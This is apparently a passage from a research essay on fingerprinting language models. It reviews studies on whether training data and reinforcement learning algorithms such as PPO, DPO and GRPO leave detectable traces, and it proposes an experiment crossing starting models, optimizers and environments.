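For all five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 in the test, the documented starting model ranked among the top two of 33 candidates. It ranked first only once, because closely related models often scored higher.

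The top row of the table is more important for comparing laboratories. Models that share only their training data are about as similar as models that share weights. Cerebras-GPT and the Pythia models, which different developers trained on the same text collection, were also more similar than unrelated models, scoring 0.35 on final outputs compared with 0.15. Two laboratories that train on much the same web text could therefore produce similar models even if they use entirely different optimizers.

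Some fingerprints barely change with the training algorithm. *AttnDiff* (2026) tested an attention-based fingerprint on models derived from Llama-2-7B, some trained with PPO and others with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. All of them kept a similarity of at least 0.9992 to the original model. This is poor evidence that the algorithms left no trace, because designers of fingerprints look for features that later training does not change.

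Training data leaves a detectable trace in a model's outputs. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) fine-tuned one small Qwen model 36 times on 18 datasets from five domains, such as medicine and code. A simple classifier then predicted the domain of each model's training data from its answers to 200 neutral prompts. It was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance, when tested on models whose datasets were excluded from its training. The sample is small, with a 95 percent interval of 42 to 86 percent, and every model was fine-tuned from the same starting model.

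No published method appears to do the same for the reinforcement learning algorithm. The nearest result requires the model's weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the same data with PPO, DPO and RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its own highest-scoring answers. It measured how far training rotated the main directions of each weight matrix. PPO noticeably rotated the attention query matrices, RAFT mostly changed the feed-forward layers, and DPO changed little anywhere.

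This suggests that algorithms can leave different marks on the weights, but it does not show that GRPO can be identified in a released model. The comparison did not include GRPO, and it required knowing the starting model. The amount of training also affects the measure. In a separate test with ordinary fine-tuning, similarity to the starting model fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as the researchers increased the data from 10 to 100 percent of a dataset. A classifier would therefore have to distinguish the effect of a different algorithm from the effect of a longer run with the same one.

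Outputs might contain usable clues as well. In their Countdown study, Park, Kaur and Arora also sorted solutions by their pattern of arithmetic steps. More patterns disappeared completely under PPO than under GRPO, and more of those that remained were always correct. This result comes from their single PPO run.

### Crossing starting models, optimizers and environments

An experiment that trains each of several starting models with each of several optimizers could also measure how alike different laboratories' models are if it varied the training environment. For example, researchers could train four starting models with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and PPO in two environments, such as mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards and forecasting with graded ones. Two random seeds for each combination would give 48 trained models. The starting models should come from different developers and have been trained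 on as little text as possible from a common teacher model.

The most useful pairs would resemble models from two laboratories, with different starting models and different environments. There would be 432 such pairs, of which 144 share an optimizer and 288 do not. If S is a measure of likeness, the optimizer's contribution is the difference between the two averages:

$$\Delta=\bar S_{\text{same optimizer}}-\bar S_{\text{different optimizer}}$$

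Researchers would calculate Δ separately for types of quirk and for specific errors, using tasks from neither environment. For quirks, they would record how each model differs from its starting model in the relative length of its wrong answers, the number of distinct solutions it finds and the calibration of its stated probabilities. For errors, they would measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer and subtract the rate for their starting models. If GRPO gives models the same types of quirk but not the same specific errors, Δ should be positive for quirks and close to zero for errors.

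Calibration would be an especially demanding test because only the forecasting environment rewards stated probabilities. Two models trained in different environments would share GRPO's overconfidence only if it spread beyond the task that caused it, or if mathematics training produced it in some other way.

The comparison should use checkpoints with similar accuracy, because more accurate models tend to share more errors. The 432 pairs are not independent, since each model appears in 18 of them. Researchers could account for this by shuffling the optimizer labels among models that share a starting model and environment, and checking how often the shuffled labels give a Δ at least as large.

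Rane's approach would provide a stricter test. Researchers could train a classifier to identify the optimizer from the outputs of models built on three of the four starting models, then test it on models built on the fourth. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers could then give all 48 models the same further fine-tuning and run the classifier again, to see whether a trace that is readable after reinforcement learning survives the kind of training laboratories often do before release.
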